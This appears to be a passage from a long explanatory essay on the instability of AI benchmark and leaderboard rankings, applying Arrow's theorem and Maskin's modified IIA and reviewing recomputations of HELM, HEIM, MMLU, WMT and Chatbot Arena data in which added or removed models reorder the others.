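The layered rule also creates reversals that mean win rate would not. Suppose A beats B on nine of ten tasks, and a new model D beats A on all ten but loses to B on the one task that B wins. D dominates A but not B, so A drops to the second layer while B stays in the top one and is now ranked above A. Under mean win rate, A would have nine wins and B two, so A would stay ahead. The layered rule can therefore be very sensitive to strong new models, even though weak ones don't affect the top layer. It also rewards a model for excelling at one task even if it does badly on all the others.

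### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem implies that every ordinal rule meeting the other conditions produces reversals on some table of results, so replacing mean win rate with another such rule can't eliminate them. As Zhang and Hardt point out, the theorem is not quantitative. It doesn't show how common such tables are, how many models change places, or whether the top of the list is affected. For mean win rate, the reversal condition in the previous section is more informative because it identifies the tables and newcomers that cause a reversal.

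A real benchmark may never produce the troublesome tables. Gordienko and colleagues, in *Beyond Arrow*, argue that universal domain is not a reasonable assumption in benchmarking because the measures behave systematically. For example, larger models tend to be more accurate but slower. They therefore hold that the theorem can't be applied directly to a real benchmark, which generates only some of the possible combinations of orders. They instead look for restrictions on the tables under which pairwise majority works.

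Zhang and Hardt apply the theorem to benchmarks such as HELM, but they treat universal domain as a matter of degree. If all the tasks are copies of the same task, they all rank the models in the same order. The more the tasks disagree, the closer the benchmark comes to meeting the theorem's conditions. Zhang and Hardt use the amount of disagreement as a stand-in for universal domain, which they consider impossible to check directly.

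Both positions are compatible with the theorem. It is a warning about what a rule may do with future results, and organisers usually choose the rule before they know which models developers will submit. But they may have good reason to expect those results to be far from arbitrary.

Some ranking rules are unstable even when the majority comparisons contain no cycle. In the earlier example with 15 tasks, there was no cycle before or after the near-copy joined, but mean win rate still reversed the order of the original three models. Restricting the tables avoids Arrow's impossibility result, but the organisers also have to choose a rule that is stable on the restricted tables.

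Partly relaxing unanimity does not allow a non-dictatorial rule to satisfy IIA fully. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) measures how far a rule satisfies IIA or unanimity, rather than only whether it does. It shows that a rule with full IIA must be dictatorial even if it respects unanimity only to some degree above zero on every table.

Organisers could also give up the complete ranking and require only that the comparisons contain no cycles, leaving some pairs undecided. Holliday and Pacuit discuss a 1977 theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb showing that this gains little if the rule must still satisfy IIA. The theorem covers rules that treat all models alike and never penalise a model for doing better. If there are at least as many models as tasks, some task has a veto, meaning no model can rank above another that beats it on that task.

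The accuracy chart of the original HELM leaderboard, with 28 models and 16 core tasks, meets that condition. If the rule also treats all tasks alike, every task has a veto, so one model can rank above another only by beating it on all 16 tasks. Such a leaderboard would not rank most close competitors against each other.

### Whether IIA is a reasonable demand

Maskin argues that IIA is too strict, because the position of a third candidate can contain useful information about the other two. In his example, the three candidates can stand for models and the two groups of voters for tasks.

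| Share of tasks | Order in the first table | Order in the second table |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | x, z, y | x, y, z |
| 55% | y, x, z | y, x, z |

Maskin awards three points for first place, two for second and one for third. In the first table, x leads y by 245 points to 210. In the second, y leads x by 255 to 245. The order of x and y on each task is the same in both tables, so this reversal violates IIA. But in the first table, z lies between x and y on 45% of the tasks, which suggests that x beats y by a wide margin on those tasks. In the second table, nothing lies between them, so the margin on those tasks is probably smaller.

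Suppose the three scores on a task come from an unknown distribution that stays the same when the candidates' names are swapped. Maskin proves that the expected gap between x and y is then larger when z lies between them than when it does not. For example, if the scores are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected gap is 1/2 with z in between and 1/4 otherwise.

Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, modified IIA. It allows the overall order of A and B to depend on how each task orders them and on how many models lie between them on that task. The Borda count satisfies it because the difference in points between A and B on a task is one more than the number of models between them. So mean win rate also satisfies it when there are no ties.

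Under this condition, Arrow's impossibility gives way to a positive result. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies universal domain and modified IIA together with five further requirements:

- The rule treats all voters alike.
- It treats all candidates alike.
- Moving a candidate up on some ballots never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour.
- If separate groups of voters produce the same ranking without ties, the candidate at the top also comes first when the groups combine.
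- The ranking does not jump abruptly between strict preferences when the shares of voters change slightly.

The result assumes a continuum of voters, and Maskin leaves open how far it extends to a finite number, as in any benchmark. Modified IIA alone also doesn't single out the Borda count. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy modified IIA, weak Pareto, and equal treatment of voters and candidates, but are far from the Borda count. Maskin mentions a rule of Gendler's that meets every requirement in the theorem except the one about combining groups.

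The theorem is still the best available defence of mean win rate. Under mean win rate, the order of two models can depend on which other models are included, which looks arbitrary in the examples of reversals. The theorem shows that this dependence can follow from a consistent way of estimating the gaps between models, which an ordinal table does not record.

Maskin also claims that modified IIA is strong enough to prevent spoilers, but the spoiler he has in mind is a candidate who takes first places from a similar rival. His example is modelled on the 2016 Republican primaries. Donald Trump is the first choice of 40% of voters, John Kasich of 35% and Marco Rubio of 25%, so Trump wins if only first places count. If Rubio's supporters instead rank him last and Kasich first, Kasich wins with 60%. Rubio is never ranked between Trump and Kasich, so modified IIA does not allow his position to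 affect their order.

Maskin represents an absent candidate as one whom every voter ranks last. Under this representation, a near-copy of A that joins a leaderboard moves from last place to directly below A on every task. This puts one more model between A and B on the tasks where A beats B, so modified IIA does not prevent the near-copy from changing the order of A and B.

Holliday and Pacuit make a similar objection to an earlier version of Maskin's argument. They give a Borda election in which candidate a beats c, but adding b puts c ahead of a, even though a majority prefers a to b and b finishes below both a and c. No ballot ranks a candidate between b and c, so voting theorists call b a clone of c. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that modified IIA does not prevent spoilers.

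The scores in the five-task table allow a direct test of Maskin's inference. The example below adds A′ to the original three models. A′ is a near-copy of A that scores one point lower on every task.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 71 | 90 | 40 | 35 |
| A′ | 79 | 70 | 89 | 39 | 34 |
| B | 78 | 69 | 88 | 62 | 60 |
| C | 75 | 66 | 86 | 58 | 55 |

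Model C supports Maskin's argument. It falls between A and B only on Tasks 4 and 5, where B leads A by 22 and 25 points. Adding C moves B ahead of A, which matches the order of their average scores. This change can be seen as a correction, because C's position reflects the size of B's two wins.

A′ has the opposite effect. It scores between A and B on Tasks 1, 2 and 3, where A leads by only two points, and below both on the tasks where B's lead is large. Counting the models in between therefore makes A's narrow wins look substantial. Before A′ is added, B leads by seven wins to six. Afterwards, A leads by 11 to nine, although B's average is still more than eight points higher.

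Maskin's inference fails for A′ because the models are no longer interchangeable. A′ follows A closely on every task, so its presence between A and B shows only that A beat B, which the table already recorded. The number of models between A and B is evidence about the gap only if those models' results are independent of A's and B's. On a leaderboard that accepts submissions, developers decide how many models like A′ to enter, and each one makes their own model's wins look larger.

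The inference is also less necessary on a benchmark than in an election. Maskin relies on rankings partly because no known experiment can verify how strongly a person prefers one candidate to another, but a benchmark usually has the scores themselves. Organisers can compare the score gaps directly if two tasks share a scale they trust. If one task reports ROUGE-2 and another reports accuracy, counting the models ranked between two others provides a rough common unit, but the size of that unit on each task depends on which models developers submit.

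## Recomputing published benchmarks with models added or removed

The reversals so far come mostly from invented tables. Researchers can check for them directly in a published results table by deleting or restoring some rows, applying the same ranking rule again, and comparing the order of the models that appear both times. They don't have to rerun any models, because the remaining scores don't change. The language models in the studies below date from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe how the rules behaved on those tables, not the current state of any leaderboard.

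### The top two models on HELM

In 2023, Perlitz and colleagues studied version 0.2.2 of HELM, which had 37 models and 16 core scenarios. The top two models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere XXL, swap places depending on whether the comparison includes Cohere Medium, a smaller and much lower-ranked model.

The two models must have been close. Adding one model can overturn a gap in mean win rate only if the gap is less than 1/(n − 1). If no scores are missing, the leader in the pool of 36 without Cohere Medium was therefore ahead by less than 1/35, or about 0.029.

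Perlitz and colleagues call such a swap "the expected case", given how often developers release a model in several sizes. The reasoning is sound, but the only evidence is a single swap. They don't count how many other removals would reorder a pair. They also don't state which of the two models leads in which pool, so the example shows that a weak model's presence changed which model came first, but not that the family resemblance was the reason.

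First place on HELM also depended on the choice of tasks. In the same study, Perlitz and colleagues drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16, allowing repeats, and recomputed the ranking a thousand times. Neighbouring models at the top switched places in about 22% of the draws. When the 40 or so datasets inside the scenarios counted as separate tasks, this fell to 14%. They concluded that discussing the top model on HELM was pointless. A slightly different set of tasks might also have overturned the lead that Cohere Medium overturned.

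### Eleven benchmarks with weaker models added back

Zhang and Hardt ran a broader test, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. It covers eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate. One is BigCode, which tests code generation with 41 models on three tasks. Three come from HELM and measure accuracy, fairness and robustness, with 67 models on 14 or 16 tasks. The other seven come from HEIM, a counterpart of HELM for systems that generate images from text, and each has 26 models and between 7 and 60 tasks.

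For each benchmark, Zhang and Hardt took the top 20% of models and ranked them using only comparisons among themselves. They then searched the other 80% for the set of models that would change this order the most if added. On HELM, the top fifth is 13 models, which leaves 54 others and about 18 quadrillion possible sets. Their program can't try them all, so it gives each weaker model a probability of being added and adjusts these probabilities step by step to increase the disruption.

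Such a search would not be necessary for a single pair of models. The set that helps A most against B contains every model Z for which w(A, Z) is greater than w(B, Z), by the reversal condition. Changing the order of many pairs at once is harder, because a model that helps A against B may also help B against a third model.

Zhang and Hardt call the size of the disturbance the benchmark's sensitivity and measure it in two ways:

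- The share of reversed pairs is 0 if the order stays the same and 1 if it turns upside down. It is a rescaled version of Kendall's τ, a standard measure of agreement between rankings.
- The maximum rank change is the largest number of places that any model moves, divided by the largest number possible.

In the 13-task example, where a near-copy turned the order B, C, A into A, C, B, both measures equal 1.

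On the HEIM benchmark that automatically scores image aesthetics, the share of reversed pairs reached 0.4 and the maximum rank change reached 0.5. The top fifth of 26 models is five models, so four of the ten pairs reversed and at least one model moved two places. More than half of the eleven benchmarks had a maximum rank change of at least 0.5. In a group of 13 models, as on HELM, a change of 0.5 is a move of six places.

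These are the worst cases the program could find, and a typical added model would disrupt the ranking less. Zhang and Hardt point out that the true worst case may be higher, because the search can miss the most disruptive set and they looked only at the top fifth. The added models all ranked lower in the full table, but the experiment did not require them to be dominated, so some may have beaten every top model on at least one task.

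### Why disagreement between tasks goes with instability

The second quantity that Zhang and Hardt measure is diversity, meaning the extent to which the tasks disagree about the order of the models. With m tasks and n models, they define it as

diversity = 1 − 12S / [m² × (n³ − n)]

Each model's rank total is the sum of its ranks over all tasks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. If all tasks agree, the totals are as far apart as possible and diversity is 0. If the tasks rank the models at random, the totals are close together and diversity is near 1. In the original five-task table, the rank totals are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, and their average is 10. S is therefore 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and diversity is 1 − 168/600 = 0.72.

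Across the benchmarks, diversity correlates with sensitivity. The correlation is 0.61 for the share of reversed pairs and 0.50 for the maximum rank change.

The reversal condition explains why disagreement among tasks and sensitivity to added models should go together. If B beats A on most tasks, a newcomer can help A only on the tasks A wins. If the tasks agree completely, A wins none, so no newcomer can move it ahead. As disagreement grows, B's lead shrinks and there are more tasks on which a newcomer can help A.

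A pool of two models on 16 tasks shows both effects. If B wins 15 tasks and A wins one, B leads by 14 wins. Each newcomer can reduce that lead by at most one, so A needs at least 15 newcomers to get ahead. If B wins nine tasks and A wins seven, B leads by only two wins, and a single newcomer can put A ahead by shifting the margin up to seven wins in A's favor.

The measured correlations are weaker support for this than they look. Seven of the eleven benchmarks share a pool of 26 image generators and three share a pool of 67 language models, so they are far from independent. With eleven independent points, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Zhang and Hardt also include two artificial benchmarks as reference points, which bring the number to 13 and lower the threshold to about 0.55. The correlation of 0.50 is below both thresholds. Zhang and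 Hardt also had to estimate missing scores from similar models before they could calculate diversity, and they suggest that this may have obscured the relationship.

The fit is also loose because diversity covers the whole pool, while sensitivity concerns only the top fifth. Suppose a very weak model D joins the five-task table and comes last on every task. The rank totals become 9, 8, 13 and 20, and diversity falls from 0.72 to 0.29 because D has the same rank on all five tasks. The order of A, B and C still varies across tasks exactly as much as before, and adding D does not prevent a reversal among them. A benchmark with many weak models can therefore have low diversity and an unstable ranking among its top models.

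One of the artificial benchmarks repeats a single task 100 times, so its order can't change. The other gives 1,000 models random scores on 100 tasks, and its top ten is far less stable than expected from the general trend. Zhang and Hardt attribute this to the 990 other models the search can choose from, and infer that rankings may become less stable as more models appear. That holds when someone can pick which models to include. It doesn't follow that each model added to a large leaderboard disrupts the ranking more, because a single addition to a large pool can overturn only a small gap.

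### Accuracy, speed and length as voters

The voters in a benchmark can also be different measurements of the same task. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues use HELM's version of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The data, from 2024 or earlier, cover 23 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Within each subject, they rank the models separately by accuracy, response time, and output length, with shorter times and outputs ranking higher. They then order the models by the average of the three ranks, which is equivalent to a Borda count with three ballots.

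For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models that had complete data, then added one more model and ranked them again. For High School World History, they added Llama-2-13b, a small open model from Meta.

| Place | Before Llama-2 joins | After Llama-2 joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-0613 |
| 2 | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-1106 |
| 3 | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5 |
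| 4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |

When Llama-2 is added, Claude 3 Opus drops from third to fifth, although Llama-2 ranks last of the 16 models. Llama-2 is the least accurate, so adding it doesn't change any other model's rank on accuracy. But it is faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushes Claude 3 Opus down one rank on time and leaves GPT-3.5's rank unchanged. Output length can add at most one more rank to this shift, so before Llama-2 was added, Claude 3 Opus led GPT-3.5 by at most two ranks over the three criteria combined.

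Llama-2 is faster than Claude 3 Opus, so the newcomer is not worse than the displaced model in every respect. It may still be dominated by GPT-3.5, which is more accurate and faster. If GPT-3.5's answers were also shorter, Llama-2 was worse on all three criteria and helped GPT-3.5 as a weaker sibling would.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such flip in 44 of the 57 subjects, or 77%. Fifteen models form 105 pairs in each subject, and a subject counts if any one pair changes order. If each of the 44 subjects had only one flipped pair, less than 1% of the 5,985 pairs across all subjects would have flipped. The actual number may be much higher, but we can't tell from the count of subjects.

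The set-up also makes flips easier than on a benchmark with many similar tasks. A new model that ranks between two others on one criterion affects a third of the ballots. Rankings by accuracy and speed often differ, and this kind of disagreement makes reversals possible.

Some of the ranks in this experiment depend on very small differences. An answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so output lengths barely vary. On another subject, Human Aging, the average output is 1.000 bytes for GPT-4-0613, 1.013 for GPT-3.5 and 1.027 for GPT-4-1106. In a ranking of just these three, the 0.027-byte gap between first and last on length counts for two ranks, the same as the 9.5-point gap between first and last on accuracy (85.7% for GPT-4-1106 and 76.2% for GPT-3.5). Few users would weigh the two gaps equally. A flip in such a ranking is real, but a buyer may not want either order.

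### Significance tests that depend on the pool

The pool can also affect whether researchers regard a difference between two models as real. To compare several algorithms on many datasets, machine learning researchers commonly start with the Friedman test, which checks whether the algorithms differ at all. If it finds a difference, they often use a mean-ranks test to find out which pairs differ. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against using the mean-ranks test because its result for two algorithms depends on which others were in the experiment.

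For n algorithms and m datasets, the test calculates

z = |difference in mean rank between A and B| / √[n(n + 1) / (6m)]

and declares the difference significant if z exceeds a critical value. Without ties, the difference in mean rank is n − 1 times the difference in mean win rate. That is the total lead from the reversal condition, so whatever other models can do to the lead, they can also do to the test.

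Benavoli and colleagues show the effect with seven classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories, on 54 datasets. Two of the classifiers are naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, and hidden naive Bayes, a refinement of it. The table below gives the result for this pair in two pools of four classifiers. J48 is a decision-tree method, J48 graft is a variant of it, and AODE is another relative of naive Bayes.

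| Other two classifiers in the pool | Lead of hidden naive Bayes in mean rank | Lead needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| J48 and AODE | 0.76 | 0.66 | Significant |
| J48 and J48 graft | 0.61 | 0.66 | Not significant |

The accuracies of the two classifiers are the same in both rows. When two of the other five classifiers are added to the comparison, the test finds a significant difference between the pair in seven of the ten possible combinations. With three added, it does so in nine of ten, and with four, in three of five. The choice of other classifiers changes the result for four of the 21 possible pairs among the seven classifiers and makes no difference for the other 17.

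One of those examples is artificial. Algorithms A and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets by the same margin, so a test on the two alone shows no evidence of a difference. Adding three more algorithms makes the mean ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 required for B to be significantly better. The gap appears because all three added algorithms rank between A and B on the ten datasets that B wins, but none does on the ten that A wins.

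An anonymous reviewer suggested to Benavoli and colleagues how this could happen in practice. A researcher tests a new algorithm and several weaker variants of it against one existing method. The variants are near-copies of the new algorithm and inflate its lead. By the formula above, three of them are enough to turn a 10–10 split on 20 datasets into a significant win. This can happen without bad intent, because researchers often include such variants to show which parts of their method matter.

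The mean-ranks test can also miss a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two algorithms that clearly differed in performance, along with three that were far better than both. The three never rank between the two, so they don't change the lead of the better one over the other. But the denominator in the formula grows with the number of algorithms, so adding the three more than doubles the lead that the test requires. On 20 datasets, a test on the two alone detects the difference 94% of the time, while the mean-ranks test on all five detects it less than 5% of the time.

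Benavoli and colleagues recommend the sign test, which counts only wins and losses between the two algorithms, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the sizes of the differences. The sign test often misses real differences, and the Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically. For the two naive Bayes methods, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are included in the comparison.

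Even then, the result for a pair still depends somewhat on the pool. Researchers who compare many pairs have to apply a stricter threshold to each, or some will look different by chance. Benavoli and colleagues use a correction that sets the threshold at 0.0042 for four algorithms and 0.0025 for five. A pair with a p-value of 0.003 would therefore count as significantly different in a pool of four but not in a pool of five. However, only the number of other algorithms now affects the result, not how they perform.

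### Human ratings of machine translation

Pool dependence also appears when people give absolute scores. At WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, human annotators score each translated sentence from 0 to 100. Some annotators are stricter than others, so the organisers convert each score into a z-score, using the mean and standard deviation of that annotator's scores. A system's rank depends on its average z-score.

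*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) recomputed 46 rankings from 2018 to 2020, each for one language pair in one year. For 21 of them, annotators had rated single sentences without the surrounding document. For the other 25, they had rated sentences in order within a document translated by one system. The table shows how often the order of the remaining systems changed after a removal.

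| Removed before recomputing | Sentences without context | Sentences within documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

The difference comes from how the organisers divided the work. Annotators received batches of about 100 sentences. When the sentences were separate, almost every batch contained output from every system. Whole documents take up more room, so a batch of them could include only some of the systems. If one of those systems was very poor, it lowered the annotator's mean score, which raised the z-scores of the other systems in that batch but not those of systems in other batches.

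Knowles illustrates this with batches of four scores. A sentence scored 50 has a z-score of 0 in a batch of 25, 50, 50 and 75. Its z-score is 0.39 in a batch of 0, 25, 50 and 75, and −0.39 in a batch of 25, 50, 75 and 100. The calculation can't distinguish a strict annotator from a lenient one who received worse translations.

A newcomer can change the order of other systems at WMT because some of them share batches with it more often than others do, whereas under mean win rate it does so by finishing between two models. The WMT organisers could reduce the problem by giving every annotator the same mix of systems. The 21 rankings without context suggest that this works well, though not perfectly.

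Removing a system also removes data, which could make a ranking less stable. To rule this out, Knowles kept the human translations in the pool and divided their scores by numbers from 1.25 to 10, as if worse translators had produced them. The rankings based on whole documents again changed more often. This experiment is close to a test of Arrow's IIA in its original form, because the pool stays the same and only the scores of other competitors change.

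In the 2020 English to German ranking, the order of two systems, AFRL and PROMT_NMT, reversed as the human scores fell. AFRL was slightly ahead at first, then significantly ahead. When the human scores were halved, PROMT_NMT was significantly ahead, and at still lower scores it still led, but not significantly. In the Chinese to English ranking, the organisers had declared VolcTrans significantly better than all other systems, but it lost that distinction as the human scores fell.

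Knowles chose the English–German case because it was unusually dramatic. Many of the changes in the table are small, such as two systems of similar quality trading places, but each counts the same as a complete reshuffle.

### What recomputation can and cannot establish

These studies show that reversals occur in real tables, under rules that organisers used, but they don't show how often a leaderboard misleads its readers. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive additions, while the counts for HELM MMLU and WMT include any list in which even one pair changed order. A reader usually wants to know only, for example, whether the better of two shortlisted models would still be ahead if a third developer hadn't submitted a model. Estimating how often it wouldn't be would require replaying a leaderboard's history, adding the models in the order they arrived and counting the swaps near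 the top.

Recomputing a benchmark also doesn't show which of two orders is right. On HELM, the rankings with and without Cohere Medium are both correct calculations of mean win rate for their own pools of models. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the ranking, such as the models' results on new tasks or the size of their score differences on a scale that readers trust.

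## Leaderboards built from human votes

Arena is a website that ranks AI models using visitors' votes. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the one they prefer. In the voting analogy, each vote is a ballot that ranks only two candidates.

The pool of models changes often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists five additions to the text leaderboard between October 1 and October 26, 2026. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, are from the same family as Claude Opus 5.5, which joined in September. Whether such additions can reorder the other models depends on how Arena turns votes into scores.

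### From votes to scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that ranking models by the share of votes they win would ignore the strength of their opponents, so a model that mostly met weak ones would look better than it is. Chatbot Arena first used Elo ratings, the chess system that adjusts two players' ratings after each game. It then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which is fitted to all the votes at once. Arena's *FAQ* gives this as the current method.

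The Bradley–Terry model gives each model x a strength r(x) and assumes that

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x)))

Two models of equal strength each win half the votes between them, and a model stronger by 1 wins 73%. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

Let v(x, y) be the number of votes that prefer x to y, and let N(x, y) = v(x, y) + v(y, x) be the number of times the two models meet, leaving ties aside. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed votes most probable. They maximise the log-likelihood

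log L = sum of v(x, y) × log P(x beats y) over all ordered pairs of models

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero. For every model x, this gives

[sum of v(x, y) over every other y] = [sum of N(x, y) × P(x beats y) over every other y]

The left side is the number of votes x won, and the right side is the number expected from the fitted strengths. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to solve these equations. A program starts with arbitrary strengths, adjusts each one according to the gap between actual and expected wins, and repeats this until the strengths settle.

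### The link to mean win rate

Suppose every pair of models meets the same number of times, N. Adding N/2 to both sides of the equation for x has the same effect as letting x play N games against itself and win half. The equation becomes

(total wins of x) + N/2 = N × [sum of 1 / (1 + exp(r(y) − r(x))) over every y in the pool, including x]

The right side is now the same increasing function of r(x) for every model. A model with more wins must therefore have a higher strength, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks the pool by total wins. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result and credits it to earlier work by Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues.

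Dividing a model's total wins by N × (n − 1) gives its mean win rate, calculated from votes instead of tasks. The same condition for a reversal therefore applies, where w(x, y) is now the share of votes that x wins against y. In the invented example below, Z is a weaker model from the same family as A, and each pair receives 100 votes.

| Pair | Votes for the first | Votes for the second |
|---|---|---|
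| B against A | 55 | 45 |
| A against Z | 80 | 20 |
| B against Z | 60 | 40 |

B leads until Z is added. A then has 125 wins to B's 115 and moves into first place. The fitted strengths give A a 53.5% chance of beating B, although A lost 55 of the 100 votes between them. Collecting more votes would not change the order if the percentages stayed the same. This reversal can happen when users want different things and most of those who prefer A to B also prefer Z to B.

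A near-copy of A is less useful to A here than on a benchmark, because human voters would split almost evenly between A and the copy. The copy would therefore widen B's lead, as an exact duplicate does when a tie counts as half a win. A would gain most from the addition of a model that it beats much more often than B does.

Arena's calculation is more complicated. It can include terms for the style of the answers, and since May 2026 it has corrected for two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Arena says users in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. The equivalence with total wins is exact only for the plain Bradley–Terry model when every pair of models has met equally often.

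### When the votes follow the model

In the example, the votes do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. A's odds against Z are 4 to 1 and B's are 1.5 to 1, so the model implies that A should beat B about 73% of the time, but A wins 45% of the time.

If votes follow the statistical model, an added competitor can cause such a reversal only by chance. Suppose B is stronger than A. By the formula for P(x beats y), B then has a better chance than A against every opponent Z. But Z can help A overtake B only if A wins a larger share of votes against Z than B does. This can still happen by luck, but it becomes less likely as votes accumulate. With enough votes, the fitted order matches the true order whichever models are in the pool.

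The stability of a vote-based leaderboard depends on how closely people's votes fit a single scale of strength. It also depends on the number of votes, because a small lead may be no larger than the noise.

### Uneven sampling and retired models

On a live leaderboard, some pairs of models are compared more often than others. Singh and colleagues audited Chatbot Arena using about two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They calculated each model's sampling rate, the percentage of a day's votes that included it. Between January and March 2025, the highest rate reached by any of a provider's models was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. They disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

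Uneven sampling affects only the precision of the scores if votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, but it can also change the order if they don't. In the example with A, B and Z, B wins 55% of its matches against A. If the two meet 200 times instead of 100, with the same winning percentages, their fitted strengths are exactly equal. If they meet 300 times, B leads. Which model comes first therefore depends on how often the organisers match A against B.

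Arena now weights the votes to correct for this. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, says that public models typically have equal chances of selection, with some adjustments, and that the scores "remain unbiased" however Arena sets those chances. A version dated April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, mentions extra sampling of new and leading models as one such adjustment. LMArena's open-source leaderboard code also includes the same vote weighting.

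Reweighting can remove the effect of the matching policy, but the ranking still depends on which models are in the pool. If the weights make every pair count equally, the order follows total wins, as it does when all pairs meet equally often. A is then ahead of B when Z is in the pool and behind when it isn't. The scores are unbiased estimates of a quantity that changes with the pool.

Retiring models causes a different problem. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in votes, while Chatbot Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The share of models that had almost stopped appearing was 80% for proprietary models and between 87% and 89% for models with openly available weights. Arena's current policy is to list all retired models publicly.

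A retired model's old votes can stay in the calculation. This differs from the two ways of handling a withdrawal discussed earlier, deleting the model's row and recomputing the ranking without it. The old votes may also come from a time when users asked for different things. According to Singh and colleagues, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

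They simulated the consequences with four models, A to D, and two kinds of prompt. The first 1,000 votes mostly used one kind, and the next 1,000 gradually shifted to the other. When D was retired after the first 1,000 votes, A finished lower and B and C finished higher than when D stayed to the end. D's early results came from prompts that no longer represented the whole period, but they still counted towards its opponents' scores.

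The simulation used invented and quite extreme win probabilities. For example, B beat D 90% of the time on the first kind of prompt and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retiring models can reorder the ones that remain, but not how often this happened on Chatbot Arena.

Singh and colleagues also warn that removing many models could split the rest into groups that no votes link, directly or through shared opponents. There would then be no way to tell from the votes how the groups compare. Even if some votes do link two groups, the calculation has no finite solution if one group won all of them.

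### A search for reversals among three systems

People can also apply the Bradley–Terry model to automatic test scores. Peyrard and colleagues, who recomputed the 296 evaluations mentioned earlier, recommend this instead of averaging. Each test instance, such as one sentence to translate, counts as a match between every pair of systems. All pairs therefore meet equally often, so apart from ties, the model ranks systems by total wins.

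They acknowledge that adding a system can then affect the order of two others, and illustrate this with an example of three systems and three test instances. The example does not work as printed, because system C's scores of 3, 2 and 1 leave B ahead of A whether ties count as half a win or not at all. It works if C's scores are 3, 1 and 2.

| System | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
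| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C (corrected) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Without C, B beats A on two instances out of three. With C, each system comes first once, second once and last once, so each wins three of its six comparisons and all three strengths are equal. Adding a second copy of C would give A five wins in total and B four, which puts A ahead.

Peyrard and colleagues looked for such triples in their own data on translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. They found none with more than ten test instances. This is evidence that the pattern is rare when each ballot is a single test instance and there are many ballots.

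The search by Peyrard and colleagues is weaker evidence about large leaderboards, because it concerned one system joining two others, whereas a crowded leaderboard has many adjacent systems whose order a small change in scores can reverse. If the search counted only exact ties like the one in their example, such triples would be rare on long test sets anyway, because one extra win breaks a tie.

### Adding and removing models in Arena's data

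Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested larger changes to the pool. They used a public set of just over 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models from 2024 or earlier, an average of about 67 votes per pair of models.

In one test, Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of models, such as all Claude or all Llama models, from the calculation and checked how the remaining models' ranks relative to each other changed. The family with the largest effect on a given model typically moved it by one to four places. Some models ranked higher when others from their own family were included. Including the other Claude models moved Claude 3 Sonnet up two places, and a version of Google's Gemma 2 gained two places in the same way.

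Removing a family also removes thousands of votes, and that loss could by itself reorder close competitors. Fleisig and colleagues therefore removed equal numbers of randomly chosen votes for comparison. Random removal accounted for part of the movement, but the gains from including the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families were larger than it could produce.

They repeated the comparison with single models. 42% of models ranked at least one place higher when a particular other model was included. For 38%, one model's presence or absence had a larger effect than any of five random removals of the same size. Five trials give only a rough idea of how large an effect chance can have, so the true share may be lower. Still, the result suggests that the votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model enough to affect the ranking of models with similar scores.

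Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the strongest effect of any single model. Including it moved six others up by one to three places. It had also taken part in about 14,000 votes, compared with 10,000 for the next most frequent model. A model that is compared with the others more often has more influence on their scores, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the composition of the pool and how much from uneven sampling.

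In a second test, Fleisig and colleagues added as many as ten copies of one existing model, which they chose to help a particular target model as much as possible. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places. The models that rose furthest tended to have a cluster of others scoring just above them, so a small increase in score was enough to pass several at once.

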